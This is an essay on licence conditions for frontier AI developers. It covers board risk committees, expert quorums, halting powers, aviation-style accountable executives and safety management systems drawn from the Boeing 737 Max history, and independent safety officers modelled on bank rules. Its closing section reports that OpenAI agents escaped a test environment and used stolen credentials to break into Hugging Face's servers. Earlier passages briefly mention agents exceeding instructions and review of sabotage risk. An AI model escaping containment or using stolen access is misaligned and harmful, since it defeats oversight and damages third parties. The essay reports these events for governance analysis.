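Anthropic's board has seven seats. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive Dario Amodei, the president Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi held three of them in early October. The Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

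The director with the clearest background in AI safety research was Dario Amodei, who could not sit on an independent committee. Narasimhan once ran drug development at Novartis and might qualify under part (b) of the sample definition. None of the Trust's three directors would obviously qualify under part (a).

The trustees in late October 2026 were not AI safety specialists either. Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), described the Trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts in AI and ethics. One of its first trustees, Paul Christiano, was a leading researcher on making AI systems do what their developers intend, but he left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed the four trustees who remained while Cuéllar's seat was vacant: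 Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and Stubbs.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right about its members, though a body that mainly chooses directors needs good judgement of people at least as much as technical knowledge. He also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Anthropic planned to give its founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the Trust would have the right to elect most of the board. Other terms were still secret shortly before the filing, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. A regulator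 cannot assess a committee's power without knowing who can override it, so a licensee should have to file any agreement that lets someone do so.

Vacancies can eliminate an intended majority. The Trust could elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, but when one of its seats was empty, it had chosen only three of the six directors in office, and the chief executive breaks ties.

### A quorum with no expert in it

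A committee that meets the expertise condition can still make its decisions without any experts. Suppose the invented company appoints five directors, two of them experts. Three members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. The five members can form ten different groups of three:

| Experts among the three present | Possible groups | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | The committee approves with no expert in the room |
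| One | 6 | The other two outvote the expert |
| Two | 3 | The experts can block approval |

The head of product could arrange a meeting without the two experts by proposing a date when both are travelling. At a full meeting, the other three members can still outvote the experts three to two.

If the quorum were four, at least one expert would have to attend, because there are only three other members. But the guarantee would disappear as soon as the board appointed one more ordinary director, and the experts could still lose every vote. It is safer to write the experts into the decision itself:

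"The committee may approve the training, internal use or release of a covered model only at a meeting that an expert member attends throughout, and only if at least one expert member votes in favour. The committee may not give any of these approvals while no expert member is in office. An order to halt does not require an expert member's presence or vote."

The last sentence makes stopping easier than starting, so a company cannot delay a halt by leaving an expert seat empty. However, the company needs only one expert's vote for approval, and may come to rely on whichever of the two is more agreeable. Requiring both votes would prevent this, but one expert's illness could then hold up every release. A compromise is to let the approval stand but delay it for 72 hours if the other expert objects in writing, and to send the objection to the regulator.

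### Information, staff and money

The engineer in the invented case had four days, so a quarterly report would not have helped her. The Fed expects the boards of large banking groups to take direct charge of their own information needs, according to O'Keefe, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Banking Regulation 2025*. An AI licence could be more specific and require that the committee receive the full evaluation report at least ten working days before a proposed release, with any written dissent from the people who ran the tests. It could also require that the committee be told within 24 hours when a model crosses a danger threshold, a safeguard fails or somebody shortens a planned test.

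The notices should come directly from the safety officer. Under the Anthropic framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the safety reports went to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who then shared their decisions with the board and the Trust. This order means that directors learn the executives' decisions before forming their own view.

Management can also overwhelm a committee by sending it more material than its members have time to read. Regulation YY links the risk committee to the chief risk officer but gives it no staff of its own. An AI developer's committee should have a few researchers whom it can hire and dismiss itself, with access to the models and enough computing power to repeat a test. Five researchers paid $1 million a year each would cost about 1.5% of the AI spending of a developer at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of $1 billion over three years.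 The committee should also be able to hire an outside tester without asking the executives it oversees.

### Advising, approving and halting

Even if an advisory committee records concerns about a model, the company can still release it, though the record may later help a regulator or a court. A power to approve releases is stronger, provided the licence treats a missed deadline as a refusal. Otherwise managers could get a model released by sending the committee its papers too late for it to decide.

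The power to approve models does not let the committee stop one that is already in use, so it also needs the power to halt training runs, internal use and public release.

Bank risk committees mostly approve policies and leave individual decisions to managers. Under Regulation YY, senior management approves new products after evaluating their effect on the bank's ability to meet its obligations. An AI committee that had to approve every minor update would soon do so without reading the supporting documents. It would do better to approve the safety framework once a year and decide individually on new models and on changes that substantially raise a model's scores on tests for dangerous capabilities.

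In most companies the full board can overrule its own committee or replace the members. A licence can't easily remove that power, but it can state that "the licensee shall not release a model whose release the committee has refused." If the board then overrules the committee and releases the model, the company is in breach. This also protects committee members from shareholders who complain about lost revenue, because the release would have been unlawful.

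### Whether directors can act fast enough

Critics of board oversight object that directors meet a few times a year and know much less than the staff. A developer may have to decide within hours whether to switch off a model that somebody is using in an attack, and five busy directors may not be able to meet in time. Several of the people who oversee Anthropic run other large organisations, including Narasimhan, who runs a drug company.

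Dedicated staff address much of the complaint that directors know too little, since they can rely on people who work on the models every day and do not report to the head of product. The complaint that a committee acts too slowly is strongest for decisions to halt. Delaying a release by a week rarely makes it dangerous, though an urgent security fix might be an exception.

The committee can delegate the power to order halts to two members on call at any time, one of them an expert. Either could stop a release or a running model for 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless the full committee confirmed it. The delegates could approve urgent fixes but not new models. A mistaken halt would cost the company up to three days of revenue from that model, a significant loss for a developer with billions in sales but probably worth accepting.

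The arrangement would take up much of the experts' time. With only two of them, each would be on call for half the year, so the company would need either a third expert or members who are paid for a day or two a week. Directors who talk to the developer's managers every week may also start to see problems as the managers do, though fixed terms reduce this risk. A regulator can test how quickly the committee could act by telephoning the delegate on duty one Sunday and asking how long it would take to stop the company's newest model.

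## Requiring an accountable executive and a safety management system, as aviation does

A board committee can refuse a release, but it does not pay the testers or set their schedule. In the hypothetical company, the head of product controlled the launch date, and nobody was accountable for what a shortened test might miss. US aviation law requires each airline to name one accountable executive who is responsible for safety. The airline must also have a safety management system, which is a documented process for dealing with hazards. It needs both to keep its permission to fly.

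### Who counts as the accountable executive

Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations, *Safety Management Systems* (eCFR), requires each airline to identify an accountable executive who, "irrespective of other functions", has final authority over the operations its certificate allows. This person must also control the money and staff those operations need, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety performance. At most airlines, only the chief executive is likely to meet all these tests.

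The accountable executive must control the airline's operations as well as its safety work. A vice-president for safety with a generous budget would not qualify, because she could not cancel a route. The ARI and Anthropic proposals for a responsible officer do not require such control.

The accountable executive signs the safety policy, regularly reviews the airline's safety performance and must order a remedy when performance is poor. Other managers can do the daily work, but the executive remains responsible.

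Part 5 does not make the accountable executive independent. It deliberately makes a chief executive who answers for profit answer for safety too, so that nobody can blame a missing budget on someone else. A separate rule, eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, requires a full-time Director of Safety, as well as heads of operations and maintenance, a chief pilot and a chief inspector. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, can let a smaller airline have fewer of these posts if it shows that it can operate just as safely.

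The airline's manual must name the people in these posts and state their duties and authority, and the airline must tell the FAA within ten days if anyone leaves. A frontier AI licence could copy this almost word for word. But the rule does not specify who the Director of Safety reports to or protect the director from being fired for objecting, so a drafter who wants an independent safety officer would have to add both provisions.

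### The four parts of a safety management system

A safety management system is a company-wide routine for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Part 5 requires four components, scaled to the airline's size and complexity.

- **Safety policy** sets objectives, commits resources and tells employees how to report hazards. It includes a code of ethics under which safety is the organisation's highest priority.
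- **Safety risk management** is the process of analysing hazards and choosing controls. It applies when the airline introduces or changes a system, writes a new procedure, or discovers a hazard in its existing operations.
- **Safety assurance** checks whether the controls work, through audits, investigations and a confidential reporting system.
- **Safety promotion** covers training and communication, including telling staff why a procedure has changed.

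The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets international standards for safety management in Annex 19 to the treaty that governs civil aviation, and national authorities write them into their own rules. European Union rules require each airline to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the airline can finance all its activities and carry them out as the rules require. A subsidiary can meet this test slightly more easily than the American one, because a manager in London could have authority to secure money from a parent company in California without controlling the parent's budget.

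### From a crew report to a signed acceptance

Suppose an airline makes 73,000 flights a year. Its pilots use a tablet program to calculate take-off speeds. One morning the control tower changes the runway at the last minute, but the program keeps the length of the old, longer runway. The captain notices and corrects the figure. The first officer files a confidential report, which Part 5 entitles her to do without fear of reprisal.

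The safety office finds five similar reports from the past three months, bringing the total to six cases in about 18,250 flights, or roughly one in 3,000. Because the hazard is newly discovered, the airline must put it through safety risk management.

Analysts first describe the system around the hazard: the program, the cockpit workload, how the tower announces changes, and the supplier that writes the software. They then estimate severity and likelihood, which together make up risk in Part 5. Running off the end of a runway could kill everyone on board. Pilots have caught all six errors so far, but the risk is still too high on the airline's scale, which Part 5 lets the airline design itself.

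Part 5 requires the airline to warn outside parties who could deal with a hazard, so the airline has already told the supplier, which needs ten weeks to fix the program. In the meantime, the analysts propose that both pilots re-enter the runway in the program after any change and compare the result with a printed table. Before the airline adopts this control, it must evaluate whether the remaining risk would be acceptable. The analysts conclude that the risk would be in the middle band of the airline's scale.

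Someone must now accept the remaining risk, and Part 5 requires the airline to identify which levels of management may do so. At this airline, the director of operations can accept middle-band risks, and only the accountable executive can accept higher ones. The director signs a form that states the hazard, the control and an expiry date ten weeks away. The regulation doesn't require a signature, but the airline must record the outcome and keep the record for as long as the control remains relevant. FAA guidance for airlines includes sample worksheets for the process.

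A month later an audit shows that two crews skipped the comparison. The control is not working as planned, so the hazard goes back to the analysts.

The AI company had no equivalent of the director's form. With a safety management system, the engineer could have filed the short time limit as a hazard, and releasing on schedule would have required somebody to accept the risk in writing. The head of product might have signed willingly, so the procedure's effect depends on who has authority to accept which risks. A licence should not leave that entirely to the company.

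### Extending the rule to charter operators and manufacturers

Part 5 covered only airlines when it was introduced in 2015. In 2024 the FAA extended it to charter operators, air tour companies and the manufacturers that design and build aircraft, engines and propellers. The agency argued in *Safety Management Systems* (2024) that these organisations are closest to the hazards and know most about their own operations, which resembles Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based regulation. Congress had also ordered the FAA to cover manufacturers, in a law passed after two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max.

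| Who | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Airlines with an existing system | Revise it by 28 May 2025 |
| Charter and air tour operators | Have a system and declare compliance by 28 May 2027 |
| Existing manufacturers | Submit a plan by 28 November 2024 and implement the system by 28 May 2027 |
| New manufacturers | Implement the system within 36 months of submitting a plan |

The extension covers almost 1,850 charter operators and more than 700 air tour companies, according to NBAA (2024), the business aviation association. The FAA proposed giving them two years to comply but settled on three. It also exempted businesses with a single pilot from several requirements, such as confidential reporting, which is of little use to a person working alone.

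Aircraft manufacturers have an extra duty: every six months they must send the FAA a summary of the confidential reports their employees have filed. The same duty would suit an AI licence, because a summary showing no reports from a developer with thousands of staff would give the regulator good reason to inspect the company.

The FAA had asked the industry about such a rule for manufacturers in July 2009, nearly 18 years before the 2027 deadline. Boeing replied that it supported the principles but expected "small" benefits to its own safety and preferred voluntary adoption.

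### Whether safety management systems reduce accidents

*A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012) is the best-known review of the evidence. Thomas wrote it for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates transport accidents. He searched seven databases, found 2,009 articles and kept the 37 that measured safety outcomes and met his other criteria. Of these, 23 were about ordinary workplace injuries and 14 about rare disasters such as explosions and crashes. Only three of the 37 concerned aviation.

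Nineteen of the 37 studies used objective measures, such as accident rates or observed behaviour. The rest relied on survey responses about safety. Several of the studies with objective measures found fewer accidents at companies with better safety management systems, including two, in manufacturing and chemicals, that compared firms with and without a certified system. Well-run companies may be both safer and more likely to seek certification, so these comparisons cannot show that the system caused the difference. The only randomised trial did not measure safety outcomes.

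Only four of the studies with objective data dealt with rare disasters, and their results are discouraging. A European study found that scores on a standard audit of safety management predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous substances. An American study found no real relationship between everyday safety performance and major accidents. In the British offshore oil and gas industry, however, management commitment was associated with lower accident rates.

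Thomas concludes in his summary that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. He is more cautious in his discussion, where he concedes that even the most recent research could not adequately answer the question. He suggests that the missing relationship between these systems and accidents may be a measurement problem, since a company that has no disasters in ten years may be safe or lucky. He also mentions the argument that some measures, like parachutes, rest on logic and established principles rather than randomised trials. That is a fair defence of looking for hazards, but a weaker one of any particular set of forms and offices. Darby (2013) discussed the review for the Flight Safety Foundation in *SMS Under the Microscope*, under a subtitle asking whether the concept had been "oversold".

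Later evidence comes largely from investigations. After two Sea World Helicopters aircraft collided in Australia in 2023, killing four people, investigators examined the company's safety management system. ATSB's *Focus of the SMS* reports that the company had concentrated on ground handling and workplace safety, and that its system did not effectively manage aviation risk in its main business. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a thorough system for data protection and office security that barely covered its models.

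The ATSB is studying common weaknesses in how airlines use safety management systems, because several investigations have found significant problems. Its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems* also notes that the industry widely credits these systems with improving safety. In testimony to Canadian legislators on railway safety, published by openparliament.ca, a witness argued that such a system needs a mature safety culture behind it, and that some organisations treat rules mainly as something to get around.

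### Boeing before and after the 737 Max crashes

Boeing is the hard case for making these structures a licence condition, because it had adopted most of them. In 2015, as part of a settlement with the FAA, its commercial aircraft division pledged to implement a safety management system. Two 737 Max aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later blamed new flight-control software.

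Boeing then rebuilt its safety organisation. In 2019 the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee, moved all engineers under the chief engineer, and separated the jobs of chair and chief executive. The company also opened Speak Up, a confidential online channel for safety concerns. In 2020 the FAA accepted the commercial division's safety management system as meeting the intent of Part 5. Boeing appointed a Chief Aerospace Safety Officer in 2021. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for the employees who carry out checks on the FAA's behalf, whose independence is a separate problem.

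Congress had ordered an independent review, which a panel including NASA and FAA experts carried out from March 2023 to February 2024. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven staff surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Its report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (FAA), describes a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture.

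The panel found that Boeing's written procedures reflected the international and American frameworks, but many employees could not explain what the safety management system was for or what part they played in it. Boeing counted how many people had completed the training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. The company described a revision of its main safety manual only as a "Major Rewrite", so readers could not trace what had changed.

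Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to take concerns to their managers. The panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Some managers who controlled pay and promotion could also end up investigating reports from within their own chain of command.

The clearest example of a structure that existed only on paper involved the Boeing engineers who approve designs for the FAA. Boeing had given them new supervisors to protect their independence, but some told the panel that they had little or no contact with those supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures also still described the old arrangement. An inspector relying on a current organisation chart would have seen a separation that did not yet exist in practice.

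Boeing had changed its incentives less than its structures. Product safety made up about 4% of executives' annual bonus award in 2022. The company had detailed procedures for assessing product decisions under its safety management system, but none for working out which business decisions affected safety. An AI company with the same gap would have no procedure for working out whether promising customers a launch date affected safety.

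The panel did conclude that the reorganisation had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with the engineers, and it praised a programme in which trained employees explained the system to their colleagues. Its evidence is limited because it did not compare Boeing with other manufacturers and company lawyers had briefed some of the interviewees. Even so, staff at six locations described similar confusion, and surveys by their unions gave similar results.

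Boeing's system was also voluntary, so the case is not a failure of Part 5 itself. The more worrying failure was in approval, because the FAA accepted the system in 2020 and the panel found it incompletely implemented more than three years later. The panel also doubted that the FAA could effectively oversee the expanded rules. An AI regulator with fewer staff and no experience of the industry would be at least as likely to approve a system that was well documented but not fully implemented.

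### The settlement, the breach and Boeing's position now

Criminal law put more pressure on Boeing than the FAA's acceptance had. In January 2021 the company admitted to conspiring to defraud the government (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). It had concealed information about the 737 Max from the FAA (Levin, 2021, *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Boeing improved its compliance programme. The $2.5 billion settlement consisted of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total (JD Supra, 2021).

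On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. That May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disputed this but later agreed to plead guilty. The judge rejected the deal, and in 2025 the government asked him to drop the case. He did so that November but made clear that he disagreed (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). Boeing never stood trial, although it had a legal duty to run a working programme and the department had formally found that it had failed to do so.

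The FAA had more immediate leverage because it could limit production, and after the blowout it capped the 737 Max at 38 aircraft a month. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), it also accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed only to Boeing, and agreed to track each one.

The FAA has since eased the restrictions. By the summer of 2026 the cap had reached 47 a month, and in July the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue the final airworthiness certificates for all its 737 Max and 787 aircraft. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA and Boeing had alternated weeks doing the checks since the previous September and had reached similar findings.

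In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* that Boeing had paid a penalty for production and safety violations on the 737. In November, the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports, however, that a Delaware court dismissed a shareholder suit seeking to hold current and former directors and officers responsible for the problems that led to the blowout. Boeing must meet the mandatory version of Part 5 by May 2027.

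### What a frontier developer could copy

Aviation's requirement for an accountable executive is easy to apply to frontier AI. Every frontier developer has someone with the final say on training and release, and a regulator can identify that person by asking who could cancel next month's launch. For Google DeepMind, it may be an executive at Alphabet. The accountable executive should control computing power as well as money and staff, because a safety team cannot run its tests without chips.

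Naming the chief executive in the licence as the person accountable for safety prevents a company from giving that role to someone junior. It also stops the chief executive from claiming later that safety was another department's job. Critics could object that this changes little because a chief executive already answers for everything, and the same doubt applies to the named-manager rules in British banking. Being named does not give the chief executive a reason to refuse a profitable release, so the board committee and the independent safety officer are still necessary.

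The FAA's arrangement with Boeing, in which the two take weekly turns issuing airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, is also worth copying. An AI regulator could run the dangerous-capability tests on every second model itself and compare its results with the developer's. Close agreement would be better evidence that the developer's safety management system works than any manual, but most governments do not yet have enough testers to do this.

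### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

The invented airline learned about its tablet program from six errors that hurt nobody. Aviation can rely on such reports because airlines make so many similar flights that a fault occurring once in 3,000 will show up within weeks. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, and each differs from the last.

Once a model is in use, its developer sees many minor incidents, such as users getting round safeguards, agents exceeding their instructions or monitoring tools missing something. Collecting these reports takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. However, the American study that Thomas reviewed found no real relationship between everyday safety and major accidents even in established industries, so a fall in minor incidents would be weak evidence that a catastrophe had become less likely.

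Aviation's hazards are also well understood. The analysts knew what happens when a plane runs out of runway, and could estimate how often pilots would miss the error. For a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon, the severity is clear enough but the likelihood is mostly guesswork. A developer that had to rate this risk on an airline's scale could choose a likelihood estimate that produced an acceptable rating.

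Writers on AI governance differ on how much this matters. Stelling and colleagues see the problem mainly as a failure to adopt established methods, whereas Schuett and colleagues think the risks are still too poorly understood for detailed rules. These positions are more compatible than they seem, because assigning responsibility for a hazard requires much less knowledge of it than scoring it does.

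A licence could therefore assign responsibility as Part 5 does, without the numerical scale: "The licensee shall name one accountable executive, who has final authority over the training, internal use and release of covered models and who controls the money, staff and computing power they require. Only the accountable executive may accept a risk of catastrophic harm, and shall do so in writing, with reasons and an expiry date. Acceptance does not replace the approval of the board risk committee."

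The drafter would also need to define "hazard". Part 5 limits the term to conditions that could "foreseeably" cause or contribute to an accident. When the FAA rewrote the rule in 2024, it considered replacing that word with "potential to" and decided against it. The narrower wording is reasonable for an industry that has studied its accidents for a century, but under an AI licence a developer could easily argue that nobody had foreseen what its new model would do. The broader wording would produce more false alarms, and the safety team would need enough staff to sort through them.

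## Making safety officers and teams independent of product lines

An accountable executive who controls the launch date, money and chips also controls the people best placed to tell her that a model isn't ready. The board committee can overrule her, but only if those people tell it that something is wrong. So a licence that relies on an executive and a committee also needs safety staff who can disagree without losing their jobs, pay or access to the model.

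### The three lines of defence

Banks usually keep risk oversight independent of business lines through three lines of defence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, describes them in guidelines known as the heightened standards. Front line units, such as a lending department, must manage the risks of their own business. Independent risk management makes its own assessment of those risks and reports serious disagreements upwards. Internal audit checks whether the other two follow the bank's risk rules and reports to the board's audit committee.

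The OCC's definition of the front line includes any unit that earns revenue or cuts costs, and units that provide technology services to the rest of the bank.

By that definition, most of a frontier developer is front line, including the researchers who train the models and the engineers who run the computing clusters. So are many safety researchers, because a team that trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons is building part of the product. The evaluators who test whether the refusals hold up under attack should belong to the independent risk staff, under the safety officer. Internal auditors would check that the evaluators ran the tests the safety framework requires and that somebody acted on the results. They would not normally repeat the tests themselves.

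Some people will both develop models and test their safety. A researcher might design a training method in the spring and measure in the autumn whether it made the model safer. American nuclear regulators addressed a similar problem in 1970 by barring people from inspecting their own work. A frontier AI licence could apply the same rule without moving anyone to a new department, since the researcher could still test her colleagues' methods.

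Everyone at the hypothetical company worked in the front line, so nobody outside the product side reviewed the testers' time limit. An internal auditor might have found the mistake, but probably only months after the release.

The three lines of defence have a mixed reputation in banking. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that they had given banks a false sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the front line. Writing clauses that give such staff this status is harder than drawing the lines on an organisation chart.

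### Four rules that protect independence

Regulation YY requires a bank's chief risk officer to report to both the risk committee and the chief executive. It also requires the company to set the officer's pay and incentives so that they are "consistent with providing an objective assessment of the risks taken". The rule does not specify who may dismiss the officer.

Under the OCC's standards, the board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive, who ranks one level below the chief executive and has "unrestricted access" to the board. The standards also provide that "No front line unit executive oversees any independent risk management unit".

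Appendix B to Part 50 of the American nuclear regulations required plant owners to have quality-assurance staff report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflicted with safety, but it let each owner choose its own organisation chart.

Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, an organisation may not tell its data protection officer how to do the job, and the officer may not be "dismissed or penalised" for doing it. The law requires public bodies and many companies to appoint one.

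| Clause | Regulation YY | OCC heightened standards | Nuclear Appendix B | GDPR Article 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Chief executive and risk committee | One level below the chief executive, with access to the board | Managers with enough independence from cost and schedule | Highest management level |
| Dismissal | No provision | Board or risk committee must approve | No provision | Not for doing the job |
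| Pay | Must fit objective risk assessment | Board or risk committee must approve | No provision | No penalty for doing the job |
| Resources | No provision | Enough staff for the role | No specific provision | Whatever the tasks require |
| Escalation | Reports problems to the committee | Must tell the board of serious disagreements with the chief executive | Access to managers as needed | Reports directly to the top |

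The OCC's model is the most complete, though it may soon apply to far fewer banks. It covers banks with at least $50 billion in assets. OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The American Bankers Association supported the change and agreed with the OCC that the standards were "overly prescriptive", but preferred that the agency consider rescinding them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA urges OCC to rescind heightened supervisory standards threshold* (2026). The bulletins OCC (2026) had issued by 13 November include no final rule, so the $50 billion threshold still appears to be in force.

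The bankers' complaint carries less weight for a frontier AI licence, which would probably cover about eight companies, the same as the number of banks that the OCC still wants to hold to the standards. Two lesser provisions are also worth copying. The OCC can apply the standards to a smaller bank if its operations are highly complex or unusually risky, and an AI regulator would want the same power over a small developer with a very capable model. A bank may adopt its parent's risk framework unchanged only if the two have substantially the same risks, which it can normally show by holding at least 95% of the parent's assets. Google DeepMind could not meet a similar test, given the rest of Alphabet's business, and would need its own safety officer.

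### Writing the clauses for a frontier developer

The reporting clause should state whom the safety officer may not report to. It could read, "No executive responsible for training, selling or providing computing power for covered models shall oversee the safety officer or the officer's staff." It covers training because a chief scientist may want the next model released as much as the head of sales does.

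The OCC's approach to dismissal is stronger than the European one. Article 38 forbids dismissal only for a particular reason, so a company can give a different reason and leave the officer to prove in court that it is false. The OCC's clause requires the board to approve any removal before it takes effect, whatever the reason. A licence could include both protections and also require the company to tell the regulator why an officer left.

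Pay is harder to separate from launches at an AI company than at a bank. Frontier developers pay senior staff largely in shares, whose value depends on successful releases, so cancelling the safety officer's launch bonus would remove only a small part of the incentive to approve them. Paying the officer entirely in cash would remove more of it, but could make the job hard to fill if rival offers include shares worth millions of dollars. A reasonable compromise would be to pay only the officer and the two or three deputies who sign off on releases entirely in cash, and let other evaluators hold shares as long as no part of their pay depends on a launch date.

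The officer also needs a budget of computing power that the product side cannot cut. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be spread over four years. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise, because it did not publish how much computing power it had secured or how much it gave the team each month.

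A licence could instead set the amount of computing power for each model: "For each covered model, the safety officer may use computing power equal to at least 2% of that used in its final training run, at times the officer chooses." For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that would be 2 × 10^24 operations. The 2% is only a starting point, and the regulator would need to revise it as it learned how much computing power thorough testing needs. The officer's control over timing matters as much as the amount, since a team that gets its chips the week after launch cannot use them to test the model before release.

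A separate licence clause should give the safety officer's staff access to the models. They should be able to test a version without safeguards, to see what the model could do if somebody removed them. They should also be able to see the logs of internal use and any written reasoning the model produces, without needing permission from the team that trained it.

Escalation works better as a duty than as a right. The OCC expects independent risk managers to tell the board about significant disagreements with the chief executive, so a manager who does this is doing her job. If she only had a right to go to the board, she would have to decide whether to use it, and her colleagues might see using it as disloyal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled in a 2024 interview that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board, according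 to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. This is only his account, but a duty to report would make such a warning hard to justify.

The duty could read: "If the safety officer and the accountable executive disagree about whether a covered model is safe to train, use or release, the officer shall inform the board risk committee and the regulator in writing within 24 hours. The licensee shall not proceed until the committee has decided." Under this clause, the engineer at the invented company would have had to convince only the safety officer in her four days, and the launch would have waited for the committee's decision.

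Under this clause, an officer who objected to everything could delay every release until the committee met, so the licence should set the committee a deadline, perhaps ten working days. A missed deadline should count as a refusal, as with the committee's other approvals.

### What developers do now

Anthropic has the best-known post of this kind. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose main task is to ensure that the company designs and carries out the policy effectively. In the 2024 version, the officer approved training and release decisions together with the chief executive and had to notify the board of any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe. Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer went to members of the board. The policy did not require the board's consent to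 remove the officer.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. The OCC's rule would have disqualified him if the regulator counted model research as front line work. But a co-founder understands the models and is much harder to push aside than a hired official. Anthropic's choice favoured influence over independence, and a licence that required independence would need its other clauses to give an outsider comparable influence.

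OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on a staff group, the Safety Advisory Group, to review the evidence on a model's risks and safeguards and make recommendations to the company's leaders. The group can challenge the leaders, but they make the decisions, which the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's framework does not name a particular body.

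Internal audit is the least developed of the three lines. Jonas Schuett was among the first to propose it for frontier developers, and Gomez, Buick and colleagues set out options for implementing it in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). They found that outside assurance consisted mostly of security certificates and tests of particular capabilities, and found little evidence that anyone independent checked how the companies made decisions or whether they complied with their own frameworks.

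Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date, because decision rights change less often than models. But such an audit can miss what happens in practice. Before its 2017 breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented policies for managing risks and incidents but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

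Choosing an auditor involves a similar trade-off. Employees can examine secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may not trust an internal audit. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may also sell consultancy to the developer, and the developer may be reluctant to share its most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself.

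The main limit of any audit is its speed. Auditors normally review high-risk areas once a year, but the paper puts the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so three models could come out between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Auditors could not have helped the engineer in the four days before launch, so a licence should not let a company substitute an audit function for a safety officer. It could require a yearly governance audit, plus a rapid review whenever the company releases a model over the officer's objection.

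### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at the company; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

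OpenAI said an investigation found that the fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. OpenAI did not specify the violations or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

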